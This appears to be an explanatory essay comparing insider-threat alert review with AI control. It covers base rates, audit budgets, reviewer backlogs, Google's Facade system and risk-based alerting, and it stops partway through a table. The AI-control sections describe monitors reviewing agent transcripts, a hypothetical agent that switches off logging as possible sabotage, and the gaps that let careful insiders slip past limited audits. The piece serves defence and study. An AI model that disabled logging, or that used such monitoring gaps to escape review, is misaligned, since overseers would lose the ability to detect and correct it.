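# Limited human review of alerts in insider-threat programmes and AI control

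## Two kinds of insider and the people who check on them

An insider is someone or something that has authorised access to an organisation's systems or data and could misuse it. For most of the history of computer security, the word meant a person, usually an employee or contractor. It now also covers AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out long tasks on a company's computers, often with their own accounts and permissions. Organisations check on both in roughly the same way. Software records and scores far more activity than anyone could read, and a person reviews a small part of it to decide whether something is wrong.

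### Insider programmes and security operations centres

An insider programme is an organisation's ongoing effort to prevent, detect and handle misuse of access by its own people. Much of the published guidance on running one comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied the subject since 2001. The division's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Its categories of incident include theft of trade secrets, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, espionage, workplace violence and unintentional harm. Accidents matter to anyone who reads alerts, because a careless upload and a theft can leave much the same log entry.

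An insider-threat programme differs from ad hoc suspicion because it sets thresholds for action before any case arises. *Designing and Implementing a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Trzeciak, 2024) lists thresholds for collecting data, declaring that insider activity has occurred, opening an inquiry, referring a case to investigators and requesting prosecution. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) advises organisations to form a threat management team with members from several disciplines. An executive order requires US federal agencies with access to classified information to run a programme that meets 26 minimum standards, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet them.

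Many organisations also have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives security alerts and decides which need action. An alert is one item of activity that a monitor has flagged, and a monitor is any software that scores or flags activity as suspicious. SOCs handle cyber attacks in general. According to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six detection rules from a single open-source tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week in one company's network, and the company also ran other tools.

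The SOC, human resources, physical security, internal audit and the people who book travel all supply the insider programme with data. Gardner and colleagues compare the programme to an ordinary incident response team, except that the suspect and the investigators have the same employer. Secrecy is therefore a large part of the job. If investigators want one accountant's login times, the guide advises them to request the logs of the whole accounting department and of another team, so that neither the accountant nor the keeper of the logs guesses who is under investigation. The National Insider Threat Task Force goes further and would keep the detailed monitoring logic from the agency's own IT staff. They install the monitoring software, but they also hold most of the privileged accounts, which need extra monitoring.

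### Why insiders are hard to spot

An outsider has to break in, which may leave traces, but an employee logs in with a valid password and opens files that the job allows them to open. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, describing insiders as "needles in boxes of needles". Nearly everything that even a malicious employee does in a week is ordinary work.

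The amount of data an insider accesses is sometimes enough to expose them. In the four months before he left for another company, a research chemist in one CERT case accessed more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts containing his employer's trade secrets. That was 15 times as much as the next heaviest user downloaded, and it was unrelated to his research, but his employer noticed only after he had resigned.

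A thief who wants one chip design never produces such a spike. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe the insider-detection system that Google has used since 2018, which they built to score single accesses for this reason. They also describe how an analyst thinks when someone opens a sensitive document. If the document belongs to a team that the person works with, the access is probably normal. If neither the person nor their team has ever worked with the document's owners, it may deserve a closer look. The access itself is identical in both cases, so the analyst needs facts about role, team and projects to tell them apart. Gathering those facts takes time, so a person can do it for only a few events.

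### The path of an employee alert

Suppose an engineer who has just resigned copies a folder of design files to a USB drive at nine in the evening. The steps described below come from the published guidance.

Checking on an insider first requires a record of what they did. Gardner and colleagues point out that copying local files to removable media leaves no trace on the network, so software on the laptop must record it. A usable log entry shows who acted, what they did and whether it succeeded, when, and on which machine. The entry then goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and alerts from many sources in one place.

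A monitor there tests the entry against its triggers, which are logical conditions that produce an alert when the data meet them. A USB copy alone might be too common to flag. But human resources should have told the programme about the resignation, which makes the copy more suspicious. Malicious insiders often act within 90 days of their termination, so under the CERT guidance analysts review at least the previous 90 days of a leaver's activity. The resignation, the late hour and the design files are together enough for an alert.

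The alert now waits for triage, in which a first-line analyst decides which alerts to close, which to examine and in what order. The analyst works either in the SOC or in the insider programme's own "hub", where the programme brings its data together. Trzeciak suggests starting with known problems, such as policy violations or the removal of sensitive data, then moving to odd patterns and unexplained errors, and finally to normal activity. Our engineer's alert would rank high, but the analyst still looks for an innocent explanation, which a personnel record or a help-desk ticket often provides. For example, a manager may have asked for a handover copy. Most alerts in a SOC turn out to be false, so most of the job is closing them.

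If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, they escalate the case, which means passing it on for investigation or action. A person then carries out an audit, which is a full examination of the case. US agencies call the first stage a preliminary inquiry, and either the programme's staff or a separate office of trained investigators may conduct it. They can draw on email, records of building access and travel, disciplinary files and performance reviews. Lawyers are involved throughout, partly to protect the engineer's privacy and partly so that the evidence will withstand challenge in court. Investigators also have to be discreet about the inquiry. Gardner and colleagues warn that nobody can fully withdraw an allegation once it is out, and that it can ruin an innocent person's career.

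Whoever the organisation has named in advance, not the analyst who first read the alert, decides what happens to the engineer, usually with advice from human resources and counsel. They might dismiss the engineer and call the police, or watch more closely for a while and collect evidence. A federal agency can refer a serious case to the FBI and send a minor one to its own security office or employee assistance service. The National Insider Threat Task Force reports that most agencies then track how outside referrals end and use the results to train their detection staff. Without this feedback, which is easy to neglect, analysts have little way of learning which escalations were right.

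### AI agents and the idea of control

Guidance on human insiders has not been adequately updated to account for AI agents. When CISA revised its main insider guide in September 2026, the new AI material dealt with people using AI to deceive employees. SecureWorld collected complaints about this from security executives, including Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint, who counts AI agents inside a company as insiders. Most of these executives sell products for the problem they describe, so they have a reason to exaggerate its urgency. Still, classifying agents as insiders seems correct, because an agent with working credentials raises the same difficulty as an employee with them.

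AI developers approach the problem through AI control, which covers safety measures designed to hold even if the AI model in use is working against its developers. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that laboratories' precautions should prevent unacceptable outcomes even when a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and tries to defeat those precautions. In general, the developer assumes that the model may be untrustworthy, a monitor scores its actions, and people audit only a small fraction of them because their time is expensive.

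This is close to the insider programme's outlook, but insider programmes also give considerable weight to inclination. They look for money trouble, repeated policy violations and disruptive behaviour, because these are associated with later fraud or sabotage. Control research sets inclination aside. Redwood Research's *AI Control* proposes to measure whether a model is capable of subverting the safeguards, whatever its propensity to try. An employer could hardly treat every member of staff this way, but a developer can treat a model this way, and may have to, because nobody can yet reliably tell what a model is inclined to do.

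### The path of an agent transcript

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow training job, and the agent finds a faster configuration that also switches off logging for one experiment. That could be a mistake, a harmless shortcut or the start of sabotage. The evidence is the transcript, which records what the agent saw, reasoned and did during the task.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic handle such a record. They are the only companies its researchers know to have published anything about how they do this. A monitor, here a separate AI model, reads the transcript and flags the configuration change. Further filters may then discard the flagged transcript. If they don't, a human reviewer (the counterpart of the security analyst) reads it, judges whether the behaviour is concerning and decides how to respond.

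So the steps match, but in AI control, software can do the triage that a first-line analyst would do on alerts about the engineer. The software may wrongly discard a transcript that no human has read.

Investigators auditing the engineer must piece together a motive from scattered records, and they never see what the engineer was thinking. The agent's transcript is a single record that includes its reasoning. This is an advantage, though a limited one, because the reasoning comes from the party under suspicion. Auditing an innocent transcript mainly takes up the reviewer's time and harms nobody's reputation, whereas auditing an innocent employee also intrudes on a person and may harm them.

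The developer can respond to an AI agent's misconduct by restoring the logging, rerunning the task or taking away the agent's access, with no disciplinary hearing. A confirmed case is also stronger evidence about other copies of the model than one engineer's dishonesty is about colleagues. Many copies may be running at once, and whatever led one of them to sabotage an experiment may be present in the rest.

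### Review after the fact and approval beforehand

In both examples, the action was complete before anyone reviewed it. The files were already on the USB drive in one, and logging was already off in the other. When the insider is an AI agent, GovAI calls this offline monitoring, meaning that review happens after execution and nothing intercepts the action in real time.

The alternative is to hold an action until someone approves it, as security teams have long done with people. Gardner and colleagues recommend requiring at least two people for any action that can alter a production system, meaning one the organisation depends on for its daily work. The equivalent for an agent is to hold a proposed command until a monitor or a person clears it.

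The loss from delayed review depends on how fast the harm happens, as two of the CERT cases show. A bookkeeper wrote more than 70 cheques on her employer's account over about two years to pay her own expenses, and took almost $200,000 before a manager noticed irregularities in the ledger. Review after the fact would have worked well there if someone had done it in the first few months. In the other case, a computer support technician logged in late one weekend night, three months after he had left, using an account that still worked. He changed the administrators' passwords, shut down nearly all the servers and deleted the backup files that would have allowed a quick recovery. Investigators traced him afterwards and a court sent him to prison, but the organisation and its customers had already gone several days without working systems. Only a safeguard already in place could have helped,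 and closing his account would have been enough.

Requiring approval beforehand stops work while somebody decides. A company can accept that delay for changes to its main servers, but not for every file an employee opens, and a person who had to approve each step of an agent's task would save little effort by delegating it. Review afterwards lets work continue and gives the reviewer time to collect context, so it can cover much more activity. However, it becomes less useful the later it happens, and GovAI wants developers to publish the time between an attack and its detection.

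Neither arrangement adds reviewers. A request for approval takes up a reviewer's time just as an alert does, and that time is scarce. Kantchelian and colleagues designed Google's system around ten audits a day, in a company with more than 100,000 employees. Whoever runs the checks on people or agents must therefore decide which few items a person should read and what happens to the rest.

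## How a fixed number of audits limits what can be caught

Kantchelian and colleagues planned for ten audits a day, or fifty in a working week. Suppose a smaller organisation can also audit fifty alerts a week. Its employees and AI agents carry out 1,000,000 recorded actions a week, 10 of them malicious. The monitor flags nine of the ten malicious actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, which produces about 1,009 alerts. If the reviewers choose fifty of these at random, they will catch about one malicious action in 22 on average.

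### Why nearly every alert is false

The base rate is the share of all activity that is malicious, here 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags, here 0.1%. Reviewers notice precision, which is the share of alerts that are real cases.

Precision follows from counting. The monitor flags 9 malicious actions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is almost exactly 1,000. So 1,009 alerts arrive, and 9 of them are real, which makes precision 0.9%. The same count, written as a formula, is Bayes' theorem:

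precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

Malicious acts are so rare that (1 − base rate) is practically 1, so the last term is practically equal to the false-positive rate. The term before it cannot exceed the base rate, even if the monitor catches every malicious act. In the example, the false-positive rate is a hundred times the base rate, so precision cannot exceed about 1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

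Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. His example is a site with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, touching ten records each, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is 66%. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Recall has much less effect, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces precision to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more logs without a proportional rise in intrusions.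 Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still count this constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue.

In a large company that logs ten million events a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day. Google logs billions of events a day, so the same rate would produce millions of alerts, against a budget of ten audits. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore accept lower recall in return for fewer alerts. This trade-off also helps in the worked example. Suppose a stricter monitor catches only six of the ten malicious acts but flags only one harmless action in 10,000. It would raise 106 alerts, and fifty random audits would include 2.8 malicious acts on average, compared with 0.45 with the original monitor.

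Real alert streams can be worse than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were related to a successful attack. In the later part of the period, about 49% of alerts were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched something that had an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled scan for weaknesses. Another 27% came from attacks that failed. Counting failed attacks as real cases would raise the SOC's precision from almost nothing to more than a quarter, with no change to the monitor. The centre also runs an open research network that anyone in the world can try to reach, so a closed corporate network should produce fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026),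 a model of the economics of AI in SOCs, finds no standard figure for alert volume but puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, close to the example's 144 a day (1,009 a week).

The base rate is the least reliable number in these calculations. Axelsson had to assume a value. *ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020) gives a rate of about one in a million events for the synthetic data that much insider research relies on, but that only reflects how many attacks the data's creators chose to insert. An AI developer that has never confirmed a case of sabotage has no past cases to estimate it from. If the example had one malicious act a week instead of ten, precision would fall to about 0.09%, and the reviewers could not tell from their alerts that anything had changed.

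### Recall at a fixed budget

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is useless for judging such a monitor. The one in the example makes 1,001 mistakes a week (1,000 false alerts and one miss), so it is 99.9% accurate. If it flagged nothing, it would make only ten mistakes, all misses, and its accuracy would rise to 99.999%.

A monitor that raises no alerts doesn't score well on precision or on F1, a common score that combines precision with recall. But both scores change with the base rate of misuse, which is much higher in a test set than in deployment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) rejected F1 for this reason in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark holds about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, and misuse is common in it because they built it to study misuse. They report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, and call this a fixed audit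 budget. The term is loose, because a team's budget is a number of audits, which doesn't grow when the agents do more work. At that setting, a developer with a million harmless transcripts could get about 100,000 false alerts.

Recall at budget *k* is the share of real cases found when a monitor ranks everything by suspicion and people audit only the top *k* items. In Garchery and Granitzer's version for insiders, *k* is the number of users an organisation can investigate each day. They calculate the share of that day's malicious users who appear in the top *k*, then average it over the days with malicious activity. Their detector scores single events, but they count whole days of a user's activity because an investigator who opens a case will read at least the whole day.

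Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, justify the measure with three assumptions: analysts have a fixed daily budget that they cannot carry over, real cases are rare, and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The first two fit both employees and AI agents well. The third fits employees less well, because a false alarm can lead to an investigation of an innocent person.

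In the worked example, *k* is 50. Drawing alerts at random gives a recall at 50 of about 4.5%. If a ranking instead puts five of the nine flagged cases in the top 50, recall at 50 rises to 50% with the same monitor and alerts.

Recall does not rise at a steady rate as audits increase. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted one detection pipeline to different review budgets. The pipeline caught 26% of fraud with a budget of 1% and 44% with 5%. Doubling the budget to 10% brought no improvement, but doubling it again to 20% raised the share caught to 69%. A manager would probably have failed to predict the last two results from the first two.

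The value of *k* also has to be one that a real team could handle. Tuor and colleagues' system found 90% of the malicious user-days in a simulated company of 4,000 users, but analysts would have to review 250 user-days every day, or one employee in sixteen. Google's ten audits a day cover fewer than one employee in 10,000. Ndichu and colleagues recommend setting *k* to match the analysts' daily caseload, which would rule out many of the more favourable results.

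### Five shares multiplied together

Recall at budget *k* assumes that a reviewer who opens a real case will see it for what it is. It also takes for granted that the act left a record. To include both, follow a malicious act through five stages. The monitoring has to cover it, the monitor has to flag it, any later filters have to keep the alert, the alert has to fall within the audit budget, and the reviewer has to recognise the case and escalate it. The chance that the act is caught is the product:

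chance of being caught = covered × flagged × kept × reached × recognised

Each share is a fraction of the acts that got through the earlier stages. The example assumes full coverage, no later filters, and reviewers who recognise and escalate 80% of the real cases they open.

| Stage | Random audits: share | Real cases left | Ranked audits: share | Real cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by monitoring | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
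| Flagged | 90% | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| Kept by later filters | 100% | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Reached within the budget | 5.0% | 0.45 | 55.6% | 5 |
| Recognised and escalated | 80% | 0.36 | 80% | 4 |

Random audits catch about 3.6% of malicious acts, and ranked audits catch 40%. Better ranking and more audits cannot raise the rate above 72%, because the monitor misses a tenth of malicious acts and reviewers miss a fifth of the malicious acts they review.

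Full coverage is a generous assumption. If the monitoring covered only 80% of what insiders do, ranked audits would catch 32%. Spending more at one stage can't make up for a low share at another. For example, an organisation that doubles its reviewers still won't catch acts that it never recorded.

Later filters are harder to judge because they raise the share of alerts that can be audited but may lower the share of malicious acts still among those alerts. Suppose a filter discards half of the false alerts and a tenth of the real ones. About 508 alerts remain, of which 8.1 are real on average. Random audits now catch 6.4% of malicious acts instead of 3.6%, so the filter helps even though it discards some real alerts. With ranked audits, the same filter could do harm. If the false alerts it removes were all far below the top fifty, removing them would not improve the top fifty, and losing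 a tenth of the real alerts there would cut the catch from 40% to 36%.

The 80% recognition rate is an assumption, and researchers have little evidence on which to base one. Tuor and colleagues assume that an analyst recognises every real case. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that reviewers refuse between 50% and 85% of fraudulent payments, depending on the type of fraud. With a recognition rate of 50%, the ranked audits in the example would catch 25% of malicious acts.

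*PixSim* also assumes that reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. If the same rate applies in the example, where 45 of the fifty ranked audits concern harmless activity, reviewers escalate about 1.4 innocent cases a week alongside 4 real ones. With random audits, they escalate 1.5 innocent cases a week and 0.36 real ones, so about four escalations in five are mistaken. Where the insider is an employee, each mistaken escalation puts an innocent person under investigation.

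Multiplying these shares can mislead because organisations tend to measure them separately, testing the monitor on one set of cases and the reviewers on another. Clumsy thefts are probably easy both to flag and to recognise, so reviewers see more of them than a mixed test would suggest. The defence does worse than average against a careful insider at every stage. If the monitor flags half of that insider's acts, the audit budget covers a fifth of those alerts and reviewers recognise half of what they open, the chance of catching any one act is 5%, whatever the organisation's average catch rate.

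### Catching one act out of ten

One catch may be enough if it exposes the insider and leads investigators to everything else. If each act has the same chance *p* of being caught, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten acts, this chance is about 31% with random audits (*p* = 3.6%) and about 99% with ranked audits (*p* = 40%).

The second figure is falsely reassuring because it assumes that missing the first act has no bearing on whether the process will miss the second. An insider who acts ten times will often use the same account and method, so whatever hid the first act probably hides the others. Suppose the process catches 80% of acts by half of all insiders, but never catches the method used by the other half. The average chance of catching an act is still 40%. Over ten acts, the organisation will almost certainly catch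 an insider in the first half at least once but will never catch one in the second, so the overall chance of catching an insider is about 50%. If the process always catches either all ten of an insider's acts or none, the chance is only 40%, the same as for a single act.

Some evidence supports this kind of clustering. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that checks each call an AI agent makes, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of the agent's runs would contain at least one. Only 59% did, because flags clustered in the same runs. The gap is modest and concerns flags of all kinds, including false ones, but assuming independence overestimated the share of runs flagged, as one would expect.

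Yang and colleagues report a more telling case, though a small one. Eleven attacks succeeded during the period their alert data covers, and four of these set off no relevant network alert. All four came through compromised user accounts, which is unsurprising, since a login with a valid password looks ordinary. Three other attacks through compromised accounts did set off alerts, as did all four attacks of other kinds. In one of the missed attacks, someone used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The SOC found out by other means and wrote a new rule, and an alert fired when somebody later mined cryptocurrency from an internal account. One advantage of correlated misses is that fixing the cause of one may prevent several more.

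### Reviewer hours and backlogs

An audit budget is the hours reviewers have for audits divided by the hours one audit takes. A full-time reviewer who spends 80% of a 40-hour week on audits has 32 hours, enough for fifty audits of about 38 minutes each. It is hard to say whether 38 minutes is reasonable. *PixSim* found no public figure for the time per case and assumed a median of six minutes. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a security operations centre, studied with the US Army Research Laboratory, where one analyst gets through 60 alerts in fifteen minutes, or one every fifteen seconds. In this first look, the analyst only decides how serious the alert is and whether somebody should inspect it in detail.

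These differences determine whether there is a shortage of reviewer time. At fifteen seconds each, one person could look at all 1,009 alerts in a little over four hours. At six minutes each, the work takes about 101 hours, or a little over three full-time reviewers with 32 audit hours each per week. If a proper audit takes an hour, it would take 32 reviewers a week to check all the alerts and find the seven malicious acts.

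Spending fifteen seconds on every alert, instead of auditing fifty carefully, would reach all nine flagged cases. It would match the ranked audits if reviewers recognised 44% of real cases that quickly. They might do so for crude thefts, but when an access is suspicious only because of who made it, fifteen seconds is hardly enough to find out which team the person works in. Faster audits let people reach a larger share of cases but probably lower the share they recognise, so a budget that gives only the number of audits means little without the time allowed for each.

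Investigating real attacks also takes up analysts' time. At the supercomputing centre, which had a team of nine, Yang and colleagues found that investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average, and 65% of attacks needed more than one analyst. A small team therefore has the least time to look for another attack in the weeks after it finds one.

Having enough capacity on average isn't sufficient either, because alerts arrive unevenly. In the SOC that Shah and colleagues describe, 1,919 alerts arrived in a normal hour and the analysts could inspect 1,920. A queue stays finite only while arrivals remain below capacity, and here the margin was one alert an hour. If alerts arrive at random and each takes equally long to inspect, the average number waiting is *ρ*² ÷ 2(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is arrivals divided by capacity. That is nearly a thousand alerts when *ρ* is 1,919/1,920, but fewer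 than two when it is 80%. The SOC fell behind when an analyst was absent or a sensor failed, so Shah and colleagues allowed for up to ten extra analysts an hour in their model. The laboratory regarded an average wait of more than four hours as unacceptable. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) tries to forecast the busy periods so that a SOC can arrange extra analysts beforehand.

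Spare capacity also determines how fast a team recovers from a surge in cases. If a team can do 50 audits a week and normally receives 40 cases, it can clear a backlog of 100 cases created by a badly written rule in 10 weeks. If it normally receives 49, clearing the same backlog takes 100 weeks, or nearly two years.

When more alerts arrive than reviewers can close, the backlog keeps growing. In the worked example, 1,009 alerts arrive each week and reviewers close fifty, so the backlog grows by 959 a week and reaches 9,590 after ten weeks. A team that worked strictly in order would take another 192 weeks, almost four years, to reach an alert that arrived then, long after the engineer with the USB drive had left. Working in order also finds no more real alerts than picking at random, because the time at which an alert arrives has little to do with whether it is real.

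The product of five shares doesn't account for delay, because an act counts as caught however late the reviewer gets to it. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. By that standard, every monitor they tested did poorly on attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests.

In practice, a team lets old alerts lapse unread. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the example, reviewers can choose only which fifty alerts to open each week, and the rate is 95% whichever they choose.

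## How security teams choose which insider alerts a person sees

A security team that can open only fifty of its 1,009 alerts must choose which ones to read. It can rank them by how suspicious they look and start from the top, group related activity so that one audit covers a lot of it, or let software close the alerts that look harmless. Google's insider-detection system, Facade, both ranks and groups activity. Kantchelian and colleagues have published its design in unusual detail, along with a test on Google's own staff.

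### Scoring an access against the person's work

Facade scores each access to a document, database table or internal website by how badly it fits the person's job. It compares a description of the person with a description of what they opened. The person's description is mostly a list of colleagues: those they meet, those whose code they review, and those who share their manager or cost centre. The document's description is a list of the people who opened it before. The score does not depend on what the document contains or on whether the person viewed or shared it.

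A neural network converts each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the two lists. The score is low if an accountant opens a spreadsheet that other people in finance use, and high if the same accountant opens drawings of an unreleased phone that only hardware engineers have opened before.

The network needs examples of suspicious accesses to learn from, and confirmed ones are scarce. The researchers therefore make artificial ones by swapping. Suppose Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a circuit diagram. The network gets both as examples of normal work, and it gets Alice with the circuit diagram and Bob with the budget as examples of suspicious work. Some swaps are perfectly innocent, since Alice and Bob may do the same job, but Kantchelian and colleagues prove that with enough data such errors do not change the ranking. They also prove that the ranking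 follows a quantity called lift:

lift = chance of this access given the person's working context ÷ chance of this access across the whole company

An access with a lower lift gets a higher score. Suppose one access in 100,000 across the company is to a certain chip design, but one in 500 among people who work with the chip team. For them the lift is 200, and the access looks normal. Among people who work with payroll, it might be one access in 50 million, which gives a lift of 0.002 and puts the access near the top of the ranking. Because lift is divided by the company-wide rate, a rare access is suspicious only if it is rarer for this person than for everybody else.

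### From single accesses to ten people a day

Many innocent accesses still get high scores, so Facade removes those where people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time. There is probably a business reason for such accesses, such as a new project. The filter relies on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, as does two-person approval. In Google's test, the filter made no difference for documents, but for requests to internal websites and services, analysts would have to read less than a twentieth as many events before reaching an attack.

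Facade then sorts each person's accesses over seven days into clusters of similar behaviour and adds up the highest score from each cluster. Suppose one employee opens thirty pages of a single unfamiliar project site, each scoring 0.9. Another opens one such page (0.9), a revenue table (0.8) and an unpublished research paper (0.7). Facade gives the first employee 0.9 and the second 2.4. Adding up every access would put the first employee far ahead, with 27, although opening thirty pages of one site is hardly more suspicious than opening one. Averaging the scores would let a person's ordinary work dilute the few accesses that matter.

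Every day the system ranks people by this total, and analysts audit from the top, skipping anyone they audited in the previous seven days. Each total covers a week, so without this rule the same people would stay at the top each day. The rule helped at every audit budget in the test. But with some simpler ways of combining scores, it would have stopped analysts from auditing a volunteer during the attack because they had already audited that person before it began and found nothing.

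### A test with fifteen volunteers

Fifteen Google employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. They chose among four targets: a media-sharing platform's internal data, an unreleased hardware product, AI research and security research. The organisers gave them no detailed plan and forbade them to take any data out of the company. Investigators later matched the volunteers' reports to 980 events in the logs. These are seeded cases, meaning artificial malicious cases placed among real activity, which here was everything else that more than 100,000 people did at work.

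Kantchelian and colleagues first tried auditing single events. With repeats removed, Google's logs hold about ten billion events a year, or 27 million a day. Analysts who read the highest-scoring one in 10,000 would find attacks on three of the four targets, but would have to read about 2,700 events a day. Reaching even the highest-ranked attack event, about three-millionths of the way down the list, would take roughly 80 audits a day. The top events were also unrelated, so analysts would have to learn about a new person and project each time. The researchers judged auditing single events too expensive and tiring for regular use.

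Ranking people worked better. At ten audits a day, the system put three or four of the fifteen attackers in front of an analyst. Simpler ways of combining a person's scores needed orders of magnitude more audits to do as well. In the single-event test, a network trained on data that ended a year before the attack did about as well at the top of the ranking as a freshly trained one, so the result doesn't depend on constant retraining.

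Three or four out of fifteen is a recall of 20% to 27% at a budget of ten, the measure explained in the previous section. This assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they audit. If they recognised 80%, the expected number caught would be about three. The exercise also suited Facade, because the volunteers were told to look outside their own area, which is the behaviour it detects. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse files directly related to their own jobs, and that Google relies on other defences for that. The engineer who resigned and copied design files to a USB drive would probably get a low score if the files came from the engineer's own project, and Facade doesn't consider the copying.

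The method also does not yet cover AI agents. It describes a person using details such as their meetings, manager and cost centre, which an agent does not have. The researchers think the swapping technique might work for agents, but they leave open how to describe an agent's normal work.

### The dispute over the CERT dataset

Earlier results look much better than Google's. Tuor and colleagues tested their system on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a set of artificial logs from a fictional company of 4,000 people, with attacks that experts added by hand. The system counted 408 kinds of activity for each person and day, such as files copied from removable media between noon and six in the evening, and flagged days with unusual counts. With 425 audits a day, enough to cover more than a tenth of the workforce, the system found all 20 malicious user-days in the test period.

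Kantchelian and colleagues argue that such figures mean little for a large company. The dataset's creators generated harmless activity by drawing at random from assumed probabilities, but real office work is more varied and harder to predict. A detector that only has to learn these artificial habits will probably raise fewer false alarms than it would on real activity. Even so, papers that use the dataset often report false-positive rates of about 1%, a hundred times the rate Google wanted to stay below.

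The 2017 results support the criticism. Tuor and colleagues included a standard anomaly detector for comparison, and it also found every malicious user-day with 425 audits. Their own network did slightly worse when given each person's role, project, team and supervisor, and they suspected that the data were too simple for context to matter. Facade relies almost entirely on context, so a dataset on which context is useless can't be a good guide to whether Facade works, or to how well a detector without context would do at Google.

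Nobody outside Google can repeat its test, because the logs are confidential and no public dataset records both who opened which document and who works with whom. Google has published the model's code, so other large employers could try the model on their own logs.

### Innocent employees in the ranking

At ten audits a day, analysts would carry out 140 over the two-week exercise. If three or four of those found an attacker, they would have investigated some 35 to 45 innocent people for each attacker found. The ratio must be worse in ordinary weeks, because the exercise included fifteen planted attackers. Over 250 working days, analysts would carry out 2,500 audits, and even if 50 of them concerned malicious insiders, the other 2,450 would concern innocent people.

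The harm to an innocent person depends on how far the audit goes. An analyst first reads through a week of the employee's accesses and tries to explain them. The employee may never find out, but a stranger has gone through their work on suspicion of a crime. If the analyst can't explain the accesses and escalates the case, the employee faces a full inquiry, which the CERT guidance warns can do lasting damage to a career. If analysts wrongly escalated 3% of the innocent people they audited, the rate that *PixSim* assumes for legitimate payments, about 74 innocent people a year would face a full inquiry.

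Google's safeguards apply before that point. Kantchelian and colleagues leave out private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing, and they check that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among those flagged. They do not measure what happens to those people next or quantify the harm of an unnecessary investigation, so their test can't show that ten audits a day is better than five.

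This burden probably falls unevenly. Someone whose job takes them to a new team every month will keep opening things that their colleagues don't, and can return to the top of the list as soon as the seven days are over. Analysts could record why they cleared the person and consider that next time, but this would also make them less suspicious of a real insider in the same job.

### Risk-based alerting

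Smaller organisations rarely have Google's data, but most security teams can group the alerts they already receive. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners proposed in 2018 and users of the log-analysis product Splunk made popular, does this with simple rules. Each alert adds points to the risk score of a computer or user, and an analyst gets a case only when the total passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one computer within a day, malware may have infected it and begun sending data out.

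Security teams have reported large gains from this. One team raised the share of its alerts that were real from 7% to 33%, and another cut its alerts by 80%. Uetz and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the method in September 2026. They replaced the threshold with a ranked list, which analysts could read down until their time ran out, and tested five rules for ordering it. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives each rule's average AUROC over eight datasets, using the time window that worked best for that rule.

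| Ranking rule | An alert ranks higher if | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | many different detection rules fire on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Accumulation | many alerts of any kind occur on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Severity | the rule's author gave it a high severity level | 0.72 |
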